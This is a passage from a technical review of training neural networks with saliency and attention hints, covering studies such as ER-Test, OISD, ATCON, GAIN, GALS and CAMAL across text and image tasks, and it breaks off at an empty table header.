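which gives 0.208 for the full stop, 0.024 for "bed" and −0.058 for each marked word. A training step therefore mainly moves attention away from the full stop. Because of the factor aᵢ, a marked word that the head ignores completely gets almost no push, whereas cross-entropy would push it hard. This makes squared error gentler on heads that do something else, which may be why Stacey and colleagues found that it worked better than the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

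Averaged over 25 runs, accuracy rose from 89.8% to 90.2% on the ordinary test and from 79.4% to 80.2% on the test pairs that a network reading only the hypothesis gets wrong. It rose by 0.8 to 0.9 points on MNLI, a dataset with other kinds of text, but did not improve on ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult examples. With DeBERTa, a stronger transformer, accuracy on the ordinary test rose by only 0.1 points.

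These gains are small, but they passed a random-hint control. When Stacey and colleagues shuffled the hint within each sentence, accuracy fell to 89.5% on the ordinary test and about 71.4% on MNLI, both below the network without hints, which scored 72.4% on MNLI. HINT and SCR had failed such a control on questions about images. One difference is that these highlights direct the network to the premise, which the shortcut leaves out. When all 12 heads of the final layer received hints, the share of attention on the premise (and the marker after it) rose from 23% to 51%.

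Accuracy was still highest when only three heads were given hints. Stacey and colleagues suggest that heads have different roles, so training them all towards the same pattern can do harm.

### ER-Test: three kinds of shifted test

Most early studies tested hints on data from the same source as the training data. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-Test*, put together three kinds of shifted test:

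- Unseen datasets contain the same task from another source, for example product reviews for a network trained on film reviews.
- Contrast sets consist of real examples that people have edited to change their meaning. The score, called consistency, is the share of examples for which the network gets both the original and every edited version right.
- Functional tests consist of sentences made from templates to check one ability at a time, such as handling negation or typing errors.

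Joshi and colleagues trained a transformer on SST, a set of short film-review excerpts with highlights. They compared three saliency measures and six ways of scoring the difference between a map and a hint. The measures included the final layer's attention weights and the input gradient multiplied by the input. For sentiment, the mean absolute difference worked best overall. The table shows results with that loss, as percentages averaged over three runs.

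| Training | SST, ordinary test | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | Contrast sets, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 73.9 |
| Hint loss on gradient × input | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 81.5 |
| Hint loss on attention | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 81.3 |

Judged by the ordinary test alone, the hints would have seemed to do nothing. The gains were largest on long film reviews, but part of the average gain there may come from avoiding an occasional bad run. Networks trained on labels alone had a standard deviation of 6.8 points between runs on those reviews, compared with 1.3 and 2.0 for the two hint losses.

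On natural language inference, the same two losses raised the F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) on MNLI from 46.2 to 52.4 with gradients and to 50.3 with attention. Consistency on contrast sets rose only slightly, from 16.8% to 17.5% and 18.0% respectively. The third saliency measure, a separate model trained to produce the map, often gave worse results than training on labels alone.

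Joshi and colleagues also created highlights automatically by marking every word that appears in a ready-made list of sentiment words. With gradients, this gave 95.8% on long film reviews and a consistency of 83.5%, slightly better than highlighting each sentence by hand. But on the functional tests, only one of the networks trained with word lists beat training on labels alone.

### How many highlights are enough

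Joshi and colleagues then provided highlights for only some of the training sentences. With highlights on 5% of the sentences (roughly 350), chosen at random, accuracy on long film reviews was 92.4%. It rose to 96.5%, matching the result with highlights on every sentence, when they instead chose sentences in which even the most salient words had low saliency scores in a network trained without hints.

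More highlights did not reliably help. With random selection, highlighting 15% of the sentences gave 86.2% and highlighting half gave 89.8%, neither better than labels alone. A real benefit from highlighting 5% of the sentences (350) should not disappear with three times as many, so chance probably contributed to the 5% result. On the functional tests, highlights beat labels alone only when they covered all the training sentences.

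Starting from 1,000 labelled sentences, they also compared spending an annotator's time on labelling new sentences with spending it on highlighting words in labelled ones. Labelling a new sentence took 141 seconds on average, and highlighting a labelled one took 110. On unseen datasets, 30 minutes of highlighting (16 sentences) gave about the same accuracy as 24 hours of labelling (615 sentences).

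This is less impressive than it sounds, because the new labels had barely begun to help by then. On the contrast sets, consistency was 71.8% at the start, 72.2% after 30 minutes of highlighting and 71.6% after 24 hours of labelling. After 48 hours, labelling had raised it to 77.1%, while highlighting had reached only 73.4%. Highlighting therefore seems more useful when annotators have only a few hours, but labelling seems better if they have a few days.

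### Whether attention weights explain an answer

Training with a loss on attention weights relies on the assumption that the weights show what the answer depends on. Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged this in *Attention is not Explanation*. They studied networks where a recurrent encoder reads the text in both directions and an attention layer then combines the encoder's vectors. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and input gradients was only 0.37. It was about 0.65 with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately.

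They also searched, for each text, for attention weights that were as different as possible from the real ones but changed the output by at most 0.01, and they often found them. In one negative review, the network attended mainly to "waste", but the output stayed the same when most of the attention was moved to "was". They argued that if both heatmaps lead to the same prediction, neither shows why the network made it.

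Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace's search had treated the attention weights as free numbers, detached from the network that computes them. They argued that a fair test would train a whole network to make the same predictions with different attention. Their own attempt to do this partly succeeded. On film reviews, the new network's attention was far from the original's, and its F1 score was 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. But the new weights were less extreme than those from Jain and Wallace's search.

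The new weights also carried less information about the words. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave each set of weights to a simple network that processes each word in isolation and combines the words using those weights. Its F1 score was 0.863 with equal weights, 0.905 with the original network's weights and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to attend differently. Ordinary training had therefore put useful information about the words into the attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can provide a plausible explanation, but that people looking for a single faithful explanation should be careful. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that anyone who wants faithful scores for the input words should use saliency methods, which exist for that purpose.

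### What this means for a loss on attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter's training procedure closely resembles a hint loss. It preserves the network's predictions and adds a term for the distance between two sets of attention weights, but it increases that distance, whereas a hint loss reduces it. Since attention can move far from its original pattern without reducing accuracy, it could presumably also move towards a person's highlights without changing what the network relies on.

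For example, suppose a text has two words, x₁ and x₂, and a person has highlighted x₁. If an early layer replaces both with their average, then h₁ = h₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/2. An attention layer that puts all its weight on the first position matches the hint exactly, but its output is (x₁ + x₂)/2, which depends on the unhighlighted word as much as on the highlighted one. A loss on input gradients would not be zero, because the derivative of the output with respect to x₂ is 0.5.

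Transformers have several such routes. The layers before the final one mix information between positions. The summary token also carries its vector from layer to layer, including whatever it collected earlier. If only three of the final layer's 12 heads receive hints, the other nine can attend to anything.

Training does not necessarily use such routes. In Stacey and colleagues' network, the share of attention on the premise also rose from 31% to about 55% in the layer below the one with the hint loss, and accuracy depended on whether the hints were real or shuffled. In ER-Test, the attention loss did as well as the gradient loss on sentiment. A loss on attention can therefore change a network's decisions.

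### Hate speech: better overlap, similar accuracy

In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained one attention head of BERT towards the words that annotators had highlighted in offensive posts. The score for overlap between its attention and those words rose from 0.130 to 0.539, while accuracy barely changed, from 69.0% to 69.6%. A measure that uses only the ranking of the words fell slightly, from 0.778 to 0.753. Much of the gain in overlap therefore probably comes from larger differences between the words' weights, since their order did not improve.

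The tests of faithfulness gave mixed results. Removing the words with the most attention lowered the network's confidence by 0.417, compared with 0.447 for ordinary BERT, so the network depended on those words no more than ordinary BERT did. With only those words, its confidence was slightly higher than on the complete post, whereas ordinary BERT's was lower. The attended words had become sufficient for the answer without becoming more necessary, as one would expect if some of the evidence also reaches the output by another route.

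Eilertsen and colleagues found that it made almost no difference which head they trained, or which of layers 6 to 11 it was in. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it could equally mean that a single head's attention is easy to change because little depends on it.

Other groups have changed the source of the hints. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) uses the same kind of loss with highlights of morally charged words. *X-MuTeST* starts with human highlights, then replaces them with targets from its own explanation method. *Disagreeing Rationales* compares yes-or-no highlights with graded ones that preserve disagreement between annotators.

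More data can improve attention about as much as highlights do. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) trained networks to identify the site of a cancer from medical reports. Attention overlapped most with the highlighted passages when those passages were added to the training reports, but for one of the network's two attention mechanisms, adding more reports instead worked about as well. Networks trained on the highlights alone had the lowest overlap.

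Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) made the broadest recent comparison in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, training four small transformers on six datasets with a loss on attention. The effect varied by task and by model. BERT benefited when the training and test texts were about different topics, which agrees with ER-Test. Kamp and colleagues also found that highlights don't help more when a network can predict the label from them alone, so testing for this can't show in advance which highlights are worth collecting.

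### OISD: a hint from the model's own final layer

Human highlights are rarely available for training language models to reason through long mathematical solutions. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* took its hints from a teacher's attention, whereas *OISD* (Liu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) takes them from the model's own final layer and uses them to train an earlier layer.

The method builds on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several solutions to the same problem and a program checks the answers. Each solution gets an advantage A, which is positive if its reward is above the group's average and negative if it is below. OISD adds this hint loss, averaged over positions in the solution:

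A × (1/H) Σₕ JS(aₕ, tₕ)

Here aₕ is the attention of head h in the earlier layer, usually layer 6, and tₕ is the attention of the head with the same number in the final layer. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric distance between distributions. Training treats tₕ as fixed, so the loss changes the earlier layer to fit the final one.

Lowering the loss makes the two layers' attention more alike when A = 1, and less alike, half as strongly, when A = −0.5. Advantages average roughly zero within a group, so the loss mainly trains layer 6 to match the final layer more closely in successful solutions than in failed ones. A separate loss of the same form compares the two layers' next-word predictions.

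Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and averaged its accuracy over four sets of competition-style problems. GRPO alone reached 55.1%. Adding the attention loss raised this to 63.1%, adding the loss on predictions raised it to 61.7%, and adding both raised it to 64.8%. Two further runs of the full method gave nearly the same result.

The gains were smaller on other models, especially in comparison with BuPO, an earlier method that also trains an inner layer.

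| Model | GRPO | BuPO | OISD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 | 58.5 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.2 | 66.4 | 66.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 18.6 | 19.6 | 19.9 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 24.1 | 27.8 | 30.1 |

Outside mathematics, the trained Qwen3-4B beat the GRPO version by 3.3 points on general science questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, it gained 0.5 points, or one question.

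The attention loss may help partly by regularising the model, whatever pattern it is given. Liu and colleagues describe it as teaching the earlier layer "where to look", but head numbers are arbitrary, so there is no particular reason for head 3 in layer 6 to do the same job as head 3 in the final layer. Training layer 35 also worked slightly better than training layer 6 (65.3% against 64.8%), even though layer 35 sits directly below the final layer and should have the least to learn from it. Repeating the training with shuffled final-layer attention, as Stacey and colleagues did with their highlights, would show how much of the gain depends on where the final layer attends.

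## Learning from a few labelled images

Hints might replace some of the labels a network needs. Suppose an image has 1,024 yes-or-no features, each present in half of all images independently of the others, and exactly one of them determines the label. Each labelled image then rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates, so five images leave about 32 candidates and ten leave about one. If a hint first narrows the choice to 16 features, four images are enough to leave about one. The hint replaces six labels, which matters a great deal when there are only five images, or five demonstrations for a robot, but hardly at all when there are five thousand.

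In Ross and colleagues' colour task, the best hint cut the number of examples needed by about 99%, but it nearly revealed the rule. A more flexible model also needs a more exact hint. For networks with one hidden layer, Pukdee and colleagues prove that a hint about the input gradient improves on a standard complexity bound only if it is accurate to within two-thirds of the average output weight per hidden unit. If the total weight stays the same, doubling the number of units halves the permitted error.

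Rougher hints can still help in practice. Pukdee and colleagues tested hints from simple keyword rules, such as that the word "delicious" suggests a positive restaurant review. Their method alternates between fitting the labels and satisfying the hints on unlabelled texts. It beat training on labels alone at most of the training-set sizes they tried, and it beat training on the usual sum of task loss and hint loss. In a separate test on artificial data, a method that used unlabelled examples without hints performed as well once there were enough labels.

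### Small datasets and few-shot learning

The most direct test of this argument is to train on a small dataset and test on new images of the same classes. Few-shot learning tests on new classes instead. *When Does Self-supervision Improve Few-shot Learning?* (Su, Maji and Hariharan, 2019) describes the usual setup, in which a network first trains on labelled images of "base" classes and then has to recognise "novel" classes from one to five examples each. In a "5-way 1-shot" test, it gets one labelled image from each of five novel classes and sorts further images among the five, so guessing scores 20%. The most common dataset, miniImageNet, has 100 classes with 600 small photographs each, and 20 are used only for testing.

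Before the test, such a network has trained on tens of thousands of labelled images. Hints on those images save few labels by the count above. They help only if the network learns features that also work for classes it has never seen.

### ATCON: two saliency maps that should agree

Mirzazadeh, Dubost and colleagues (2022), in *ATCON*, worked with small datasets and used no human hints. They had noticed that different saliency methods often disagree about the same network, especially when the training set is small, and trained the network to make two of them agree. One is Grad-CAM. The other is guided backpropagation, which computes the input gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU unit on the way back. The two maps have different resolutions, so ATCON compares them indirectly:

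1. Compute the Grad-CAM map G₁ and the guided backpropagation map B for an image x.
2. Turn B into a soft mask, P(i) = 1/(1 + exp(−(B(i) − μ)/σ)), where μ is the average of B and σ measures its spread. A pixel with an average value keeps half its brightness, and one that lies σ above the average keeps 73%.
3. Multiply the image by the mask, run the network again, and compute a second Grad-CAM map G₂.
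4. Use the negative Pearson correlation of G₁ and G₂ as the loss.

The loss needs no labels. Mirzazadeh and colleagues apply it after ordinary training, on the same images, because agreement between maps helps only if the network has already learned something useful. The loss excludes fewer wrong rules than a hand-drawn mask would, since two maps can also agree on the background.

The main public test used PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs of 20 kinds of objects. The model was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows percentages. Overlap is the intersection over union between the Grad-CAM map and the box around the object.

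| Images per class | F1, labels only | F1, ATCON | Mean average precision, labels only | Mean average precision, ATCON | Overlap, labels only | Overlap, ATCON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.3 | 41.2 | 57.4 | 58.1 | 44.6 | 46.4 |
| 4 | 46.9 | 51.6 | 67.2 | 67.9 | 50.0 | 50.2 |
| 8 | 60.2 | 62.5 | 74.4 | 74.9 | 48.5 | 49.5 |
| 12 | 64.1 | 64.8 | 77.5 | 77.2 | 49.0 | 49.3 |
| 16 | 68.3 | 68.2 | 79.4 | 79.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
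| 135 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 44.9 | 45.1 |

The benefit disappears between 8 and 12 images per class, as expected if the hints reduce the need for labels. But the benefit is much clearer in F1 than in mean average precision. Only F1 depends on the score threshold above which the network counts an object as present, so much of the F1 gain may come from a shift in the scores, with little change in the network's ability to tell objects apart. For comparison, ordinary data augmentation (random rotations and flips) raised F1 from 23.9% to 38.3% at two images per class.

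The experiments also used more labels than the table suggests. Mirzazadeh and colleagues used 500 labelled validation images to decide which version of each network to keep, while the smallest training set had about 40.

The other dataset consists of videos of children and newborns in a hospital epilepsy unit. The network had to sort four-second clips into five types of event, such as rocking or chewing, that could mislead an automatic seizure detector. With the smallest training set, 16 clips per class, ATCON raised the mean F1 from 15.5% to 17.4%, both below the roughly 20% expected from random guessing. When the network was first trained with SimCLR, a method that learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same input, ATCON raised the mean F1 from 23.1% to 29.7%. Rocking accounts for 5.2 of those 6.6 points, and all the training clips of rocking came from two patients, according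 to the dataset statistics in Mirzazadeh and colleagues' paper. At 32 clips per class, the gains were 1.0 point without SimCLR and 2.1 points with it.

### Whether better maps caused the gain

Mirzazadeh and colleagues raise this doubt about a rival method, which makes the maps from two layers of the network agree. At four images per class, the method raised F1 from 46.9% to 48.8%, but the overlap with the objects fell from 50.0% to 47.8%. They think the loss probably acted as regularisation, improving F1 by reducing the variance of the network's weights.

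They do not extend the doubt to ATCON, whose maps did improve, though the table gives some reason to do so. ATCON's largest F1 gain, 4.7 points at four images per class, came with only a 0.2-point improvement in overlap. They also measured overlap only on objects the network had recognised correctly, so the two overlap figures come from somewhat different sets of images.

On a third dataset, SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, ATCON raised F1 by 2.3 points with both two and four images per class, and by 0.7 points with eight. Mirzazadeh and colleagues suggest that the gains were smaller because the digits are easy to find and the hard part is telling them apart. If so, location hints reduce the number of labels needed only when the network would otherwise need those labels to learn where to look.

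### Saliency in the data, the input or the loss

In few-shot learning, a network can use the background as a shortcut. Birds often sit on branches, so associating branches with birds helps a network recognise more birds but may mislead it about a new class. Luo, Wei and colleagues tested this in *Rectifying the Shortcut Learning of Background for Few-Shot Learning* (2021) by cropping objects by hand from part of miniImageNet. Removing the background from the test images always improved accuracy. Removing it from the training images greatly improved accuracy on cropped test images but slightly lowered it on complete ones, probably because the network had not trained on busy scenes. Training on a random mixture of crops and complete images worked well on both.

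For the full dataset, Luo and colleagues found the objects automatically. Their program takes 30 random crops of each image, groups similar crops within a class, and treats a group as the object if its crops come from at least half of the class's images. Training with these hints raised 1-shot accuracy from 62.7% to 64.8% and 5-shot accuracy from 80.2% to 81.2%. Exact crops at test time helped more, raising the 1-shot accuracy of a network already trained this way from 67.2% to 72.7%, with both figures averaged over several crops of each image. Without a hint on the test image, even a network trained with hints has to locate a new kind of object by itself.

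In *Few-shot Learning via Saliency-guided Hallucination of Samples*, Zhang, Zhang and Koniusz (2019) use a separate saliency network to divide each image into foreground and background. The classifier encodes the two parts separately and adds the results, so it can also create new training samples by adding the foreground of one image to the background of another. Without saliency, the same system scored 53.2% with one example per class (1-shot) and 68.9% with five. Separating foreground from background raised these scores to 55.6% and 70.4%, and the new combinations raised them to 57.5% and 72.0%, so more than half of the 1-shot gain came from the separation alone. Some combinations are implausible, such as a giraffe in the sky, and giving less weight to backgrounds unlike the original one improved 1-shot accuracy by up to 3.3 points.

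AttFDNet, by Chen, Jiang and Zhao (2020), in *Leveraging Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Few-Shot Object Detection*, has to draw a box around each object as well as name it. It takes a saliency map s from a model that predicts where people look, and multiplies the detector's internal features by

ln(e + s)

This factor is 1 where s = 0 and about 1.31 where s = 1, so it gives salient regions more weight without removing the others. The map is an extra input, and training uses no hint loss. With two examples of each novel class, mean average precision rose from 17.6% to 20.7% on one choice of novel classes and from 26.1% to 29.1% on another. On the first choice, where a plain fine-tuned detector had scored only 8.1%, other changes to the training contributed more than the map did.

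*Saliency-Guided Complementary Attention for Improved Few-Shot Learning* adds a loss that trains the network to separate objects from the background while it learns to classify. A saliency detector supplies the targets. The abstract gives accuracies of 68.8% for 1-shot and 84.6% for 5-shot tests on miniImageNet, but not how much the extra task contributed. An extra task can help without any information about where the object is. Su and colleagues cut images into nine tiles, shuffled them, and trained the network to identify the arrangement as well as the class. This reduced 5-shot errors by 4% on miniImageNet and by up to 28% on six other datasets. Comparing the saliency task with such a puzzle would show whether separating objects from backgrounds helps more than any second task would.

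### Adapting CLIP from sixteen images per class

Since 2021, people with few labels have often started from CLIP, a pretrained model that scores how well an image matches a text. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing the image with phrases such as "a photo of a cat". CoOp, a common way to adapt CLIP, replaces the words around the class name with a few trainable vectors and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged.

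Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FVG-PT*, add a foreground hint to this procedure, using 16 images per class. A segmentation model cuts out the object, and the adapted CoOp model makes one prediction from the cut-out and another from the whole image. Small new layers then learn to produce a prediction p from the whole image, with the extra loss

r × KL(p_object ‖ p) + (1 − r) × KL(p_whole ‖ p)

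The trust score r comes from a small "gate" network, which learns to recognise when the cut-out gives the better prediction. The loss compares predictions and contains no saliency map, so it is closer to sufficiency training than to a loss on attention. *Robust Saliency-Aware Distillation for Few-shot Fine-grained Visual Recognition* (2023) had already used a similar loss in few-shot learning, matching the predictions for an image and its salient foreground in both directions.

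Li and colleagues trained on half of the classes in each of 11 datasets and tested on both halves. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Parts added to CoOp | Trained classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9 | 70.0 |
| Foreground loss and new layers, no gate | 81.0 | 63.1 |
| Foreground loss and new layers, with gate | 82.4 | 63.5 |
| Mixing with the original CLIP's predictions | 80.9 | 73.6 |
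| All | 82.4 | 73.6 |

The complete method improves on CoOp for both trained and new classes, but the foreground hint helps only with trained classes. By itself, the hint lowers the score on new classes by 6.6 points. The whole gain on new classes comes from mixing in the original CLIP's predictions, which involves no hint. The method gets both gains by using different parts of the model for trained and new classes, so it has to know in advance which kind it is dealing with.

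Li and colleagues explain the loss on new classes by saying that backgrounds contain useful common knowledge. This is nearly the opposite of what Luo and colleagues found. Another explanation is that the new layers fit the trained classes too closely, regardless of which hint is used.

*LAS-CLIP* (October 2026) gives CLIP the mask as an extra input instead. It leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and adds a small network that steers CLIP's attention towards the marked region. When the mask is wrong, the attention stays closer to what the text describes than it does in Alpha-CLIP, an earlier model of this kind. But this approach needs a mask for every new image, while methods that use hints only in training do not.

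### Changing the source of the hint

In two studies, at least part of the gain from hints depends on where they point. The best evidence comes from Luo and colleagues, whose baseline already trains on random crops, so their gain of 2.1 points in 1-shot accuracy can't come from cropping alone. When they took the crops from three standard saliency detectors instead, accuracy changed by +0.6, 0.0 and −1.2 points. A detector may pick the man when the label refers to the dog he is walking. Zhang and colleagues also lost much of their accuracy when they used a detector that often missed the object.

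How much gaze data helps AttFDNet depends on the dataset. Chen and colleagues replaced the gaze-trained saliency model with a hand-designed one that used no gaze data. On PASCAL VOC, the results hardly changed (20.9% and 28.8%). On COCO, which is larger and more varied, average precision with ten examples per class was 12.9% with the gaze-trained model and 9.5% with the hand-designed one.

Mirzazadeh and colleagues also tried ATCON with integrated gradients in place of guided backpropagation. At four images per class, F1 was 47.5%, a gain of 0.6 points, compared with 4.7 for guided backpropagation. They used only five or ten steps to approximate the integral, which may be too few. Guided backpropagation also tends to highlight strong edges in the image, so it may help for a reason unrelated to what the network has learned.

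With FVG-PT, the foreground loss gained only 0.1 points on trained classes until the gate let the model ignore bad cut-outs. The gate might help similarly with any second view of the image, and random cut-outs of the same size would test this. For ATCON, AttFDNet and Zhang and colleagues' system, a suitable control would give each image another image's saliency map. Objects tend to be near the centre of a photograph, and a swapped map would preserve that tendency while removing information about the particular image.

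## Photographs: hints from masks, from CLIP and from a teacher network

Drawing a hint for every image takes too long when a collection has tens of thousands of photographs, so researchers have looked for other sources. These include a stronger network, a text description, masks that a dataset already contains, and a second network that learns to draw masks during training. Such hints take little work to produce, but some mark the wrong place.

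### Copying a teacher's attention

Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, took hints from a large network, the teacher, and used them to train a smaller one, the student. Their main saliency map needs no gradients. At each position in a layer, it adds up the squared activations of all feature maps:

Q(i, j) = Σₖ Aₖ(i, j)²

The hint loss is the distance between the student's map and the teacher's, after scaling both to the same length. These maps show where a layer is most active, which is only loosely related to what determines the chosen class, because a strong activation may have no effect on it.

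On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, hints from a teacher with a 6.31% error rate lowered the error rate of a student with 0.2 million weights from 8.77% to 7.93%. Knowledge distillation, which trains the student on the teacher's class probabilities instead, lowered it to 7.41%. On the much larger ImageNet collection, hints lowered another student's error rate from 30.4% to 29.3%.

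Zagoruyko and Komodakis also tried matching the teacher's input gradients, which lowered the error rate of a different student from 13.5% to 12.1%. But Drucker and Le Cun's penalty, which shrinks the whole gradient and uses no hint, lowered it to 12.5%. Making the gradients for an image and its mirror image agree, which also needs no teacher, lowered it to 11.8%. These were single runs, but they suggest that most of the gain from matching gradients came from regularisation.

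With transformers, the effect depends heavily on the teacher. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, Li (2024) transferred only the attention patterns of a pretrained network to an untrained one. The student did about as well as a fine-tuned copy of the teacher, though worse under distribution shift. *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (2026) tested 20 teachers from 11 families. Teachers from seven families helped, in one case by 13.9 points. Those from the other four did not, and the worst left its student 5.1 points less accurate than a student trained without a teacher.

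### Boats without water

Li, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Tell Me Where to Look*, noticed that a network trained on PASCAL VOC recognised boats largely by the water around them. Their method, GAIN, computes a Grad-CAM map A during training and adds two terms to the task loss. The first penalises any score the network still gives the class after the regions that A highlights are erased. This pushes the map to cover everything the network uses, and it needs no hint. The second is the squared difference between A and a mask, for the few images that have one.

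To test GAIN, Li and colleagues collected 50 pictures of boats out of the water and 50 pictures of water without boats. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Boats without water | Water without boats | Ordinary validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 42 | 30 | 83 |
| Erasing term, no masks | 48 | 62 | 90 |
| Both terms, 9 boat masks | 64 | 68 | 93 |
| Both terms, 78 boat masks | 84 | 84 | 94 |

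Overall accuracy on the 100 pictures rose from 36% to 84%. The erasing term accounts for 19 of the 48 points gained, mostly on pictures of empty water. Li and colleagues think it taught the network to look for both the boat and the water, so water alone was no longer enough for it to predict a boat. Recognition of boats on land improved much more once masks were added. The networks came from a segmentation experiment with up to 1,464 masked images of all classes, so masks of other objects may also have helped.

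In a second test, the network had to tell which way an industrial camera was facing, and the only clues were small gaps and markers on its surface. Both methods were almost perfect on images like the training ones. With new backgrounds and viewpoints, the network trained on labels fell to about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, while GAIN, trained with boxes on 40 of 700 images, got every image right.

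### Turning a description into a hint

Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, replaced the masks with a phrase. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. Their method, GALS, works as follows:

1. Give CLIP a training image and the phrase "a photo of a bird", and compute a Grad-CAM map of the score for how well they match.
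2. Average this with the map for "an image of a bird", enlarge the result from 7 × 7 to the size of the image, and scale it to between 0 and 1. Call it M.
3. Train a separate classifier with the hint loss λ Σᵢ |∂y/∂xᵢ × (1 − Mᵢ)|.

This is Ross and colleagues' penalty with a soft mask and with absolute values instead of squares. The user has to know that the task is about birds, but not that the background is a shortcut. CLIP supplies only the bird's location. By itself, it averaged just 73.2% accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background.

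In the harder version of Waterbirds, the background matches the bird in every training image. The hints raised accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background from 34.3% to 56.7%. When 5% of the training images had mismatched backgrounds, the hints raised it only from 73.1% to 76.5%, as one would expect if hints matter most when the labels fit more than one rule.

Petryk and colleagues then kept the training images, changed the phrases to ones such as "a photo of a landscape", and tested how well the network classified the background. The new hints raised average accuracy from 86.8% to 89.0% and worst-case accuracy from 72.9% to 80.2%. The same training data could therefore support either rule, and the matching hint helped in both cases.

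The validation labels probably also influenced which rule the network learned. Without hints, the average scores on the two tasks were 69.8% and 86.8%, which add up to 156.6%. A single network's scores can add up to at most 150%, because the bird and background disagree in half of the combinations, and in those an answer can be right for only one task. The scores must therefore come from different networks, perhaps because the researchers chose when to stop training using validation images labelled for each task.

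Attention Hints also checked the result with RISE, a different saliency method that hides random parts of an image and records the model's output. In the harder version, training with hints raised the share of images whose most salient point fell on the bird from 46.5% to 59.3%. The improvement therefore extended beyond the input gradients that the loss had trained.

The method fails when CLIP's maps highlight the wrong part of the image. On cluttered plates of food, the maps sometimes missed the meat, and the classifier trained on them then failed to ignore the distractions. In *PARIC*, Nautiyal, Arranz Gheorghe and colleagues (2025) try to make the hints more reliable by sampling 50 variations of CLIP's internal vectors and taking the mean or median of the resulting maps. This can remove random errors but not consistent ones.

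Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025), in *Learning to Look*, made hints with a segmentation model built on CLIP. On Decoy MNIST, these hints gave 96.2% accuracy, against 99.0% for the Ross penalty with exact masks. But their list of background phrases included "corner patch", so they had to know the shortcut in advance. On coloured digits they reached 64.9%, against 0.1% for the Ross penalty. For this they narrowed each hint to a thin band around the digit's edge and trained on the hint loss alone for the first 11 of 30 rounds. A hint may therefore reduce reliance even on a shortcut that overlaps the digit, if it directs the network to the outline before the network learns to use colour.

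### CAMAL's loss on a 2 × 2 map

When Hundal and colleagues compared CLIP's maps with real masks of pets and flowers, they found that the maps could be fragmented or highlight the wrong region. Their method, CAMAL, uses the masks that many datasets already include. Suppose a Grad-CAM map has these values, and the mask covers the top row:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top (inside the mask) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
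| Bottom (outside the mask) | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The mean outside is (0.6 + 0.2)/2 = 0.4 and the mean inside is (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6, so the hint loss is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Its derivative is −0.5 for each top value and +0.5 for each bottom value, so a training step raises the top values and lowers the bottom ones.

The loss is lowest, at −1, when the top row is all ones and the bottom row is all zeros. If only one top value is 1 and the rest of the map is 0, the loss is −0.5. The loss therefore rewards covering the whole object, which it would not do if the map's values had to add up to one. Hundal and colleagues want the network to consider the whole object, but they acknowledge that other researchers think part of it is enough.

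### One backward pass for a whole batch

CAMAL gets the Grad-CAM maps of a whole batch from one backward pass by differentiating the sum of the class scores, S = y₁ + y₂ + … . For image b,

∂S/∂A_b = ∂y_b/∂A_b + Σ ∂y_c/∂A_b

where the sum runs over all other images c. Every term in it is zero if the network processes each image independently. For example, if y₁ = 2a₁ and y₂ = 3a₂, one pass through 2a₁ + 3a₂ gives the derivatives 2 and 3, exactly as two separate passes would.

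Suppose a normalisation layer first subtracts the batch average from a₁ and a₂. Then y₁ = a₁ − a₂ and y₂ = 1.5a₂ − 1.5a₁. The derivative of y₁ with respect to a₁ is 1, but the derivative of the sum is −0.5, so the shortcut gives the wrong map. Only layers after the chosen feature maps can cause this error. In a ResNet, only an average over positions and a linear layer follow the last block, so maps taken from that block's output are exact.

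Across the three datasets, CAMAL increased training time by at most 5% for ResNet and by 30–73% for the other networks.

### Overlap and accuracy

Hundal and colleagues tested six pretrained networks on three datasets. ResNet, ConvNeXt and EfficientNet are convolutional, ViT and Swin are transformers, and MaxViT combines both designs. The datasets cover breast ultrasound scans, 37 breeds of cats and dogs, and 102 kinds of flowers. They trained each of the 18 combinations of network and dataset ten times, holding out a different tenth of the data for testing each time. The test images always came from the same source as the training images, so they did not measure performance under distribution shift.

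The overlap score is the intersection over union between the mask and the part of the Grad-CAM map above 0.7. The table gives overlap and accuracy on the pets, in per cent. The results without hints come from a separate comparison, in which Hundal and colleagues retrained CAMAL and got similar scores.

| Network | Overlap, no hints | Overlap, CLIP hints | Overlap, CAMAL | Accuracy, no hints | Accuracy, CLIP hints | Accuracy, CAMAL |
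|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
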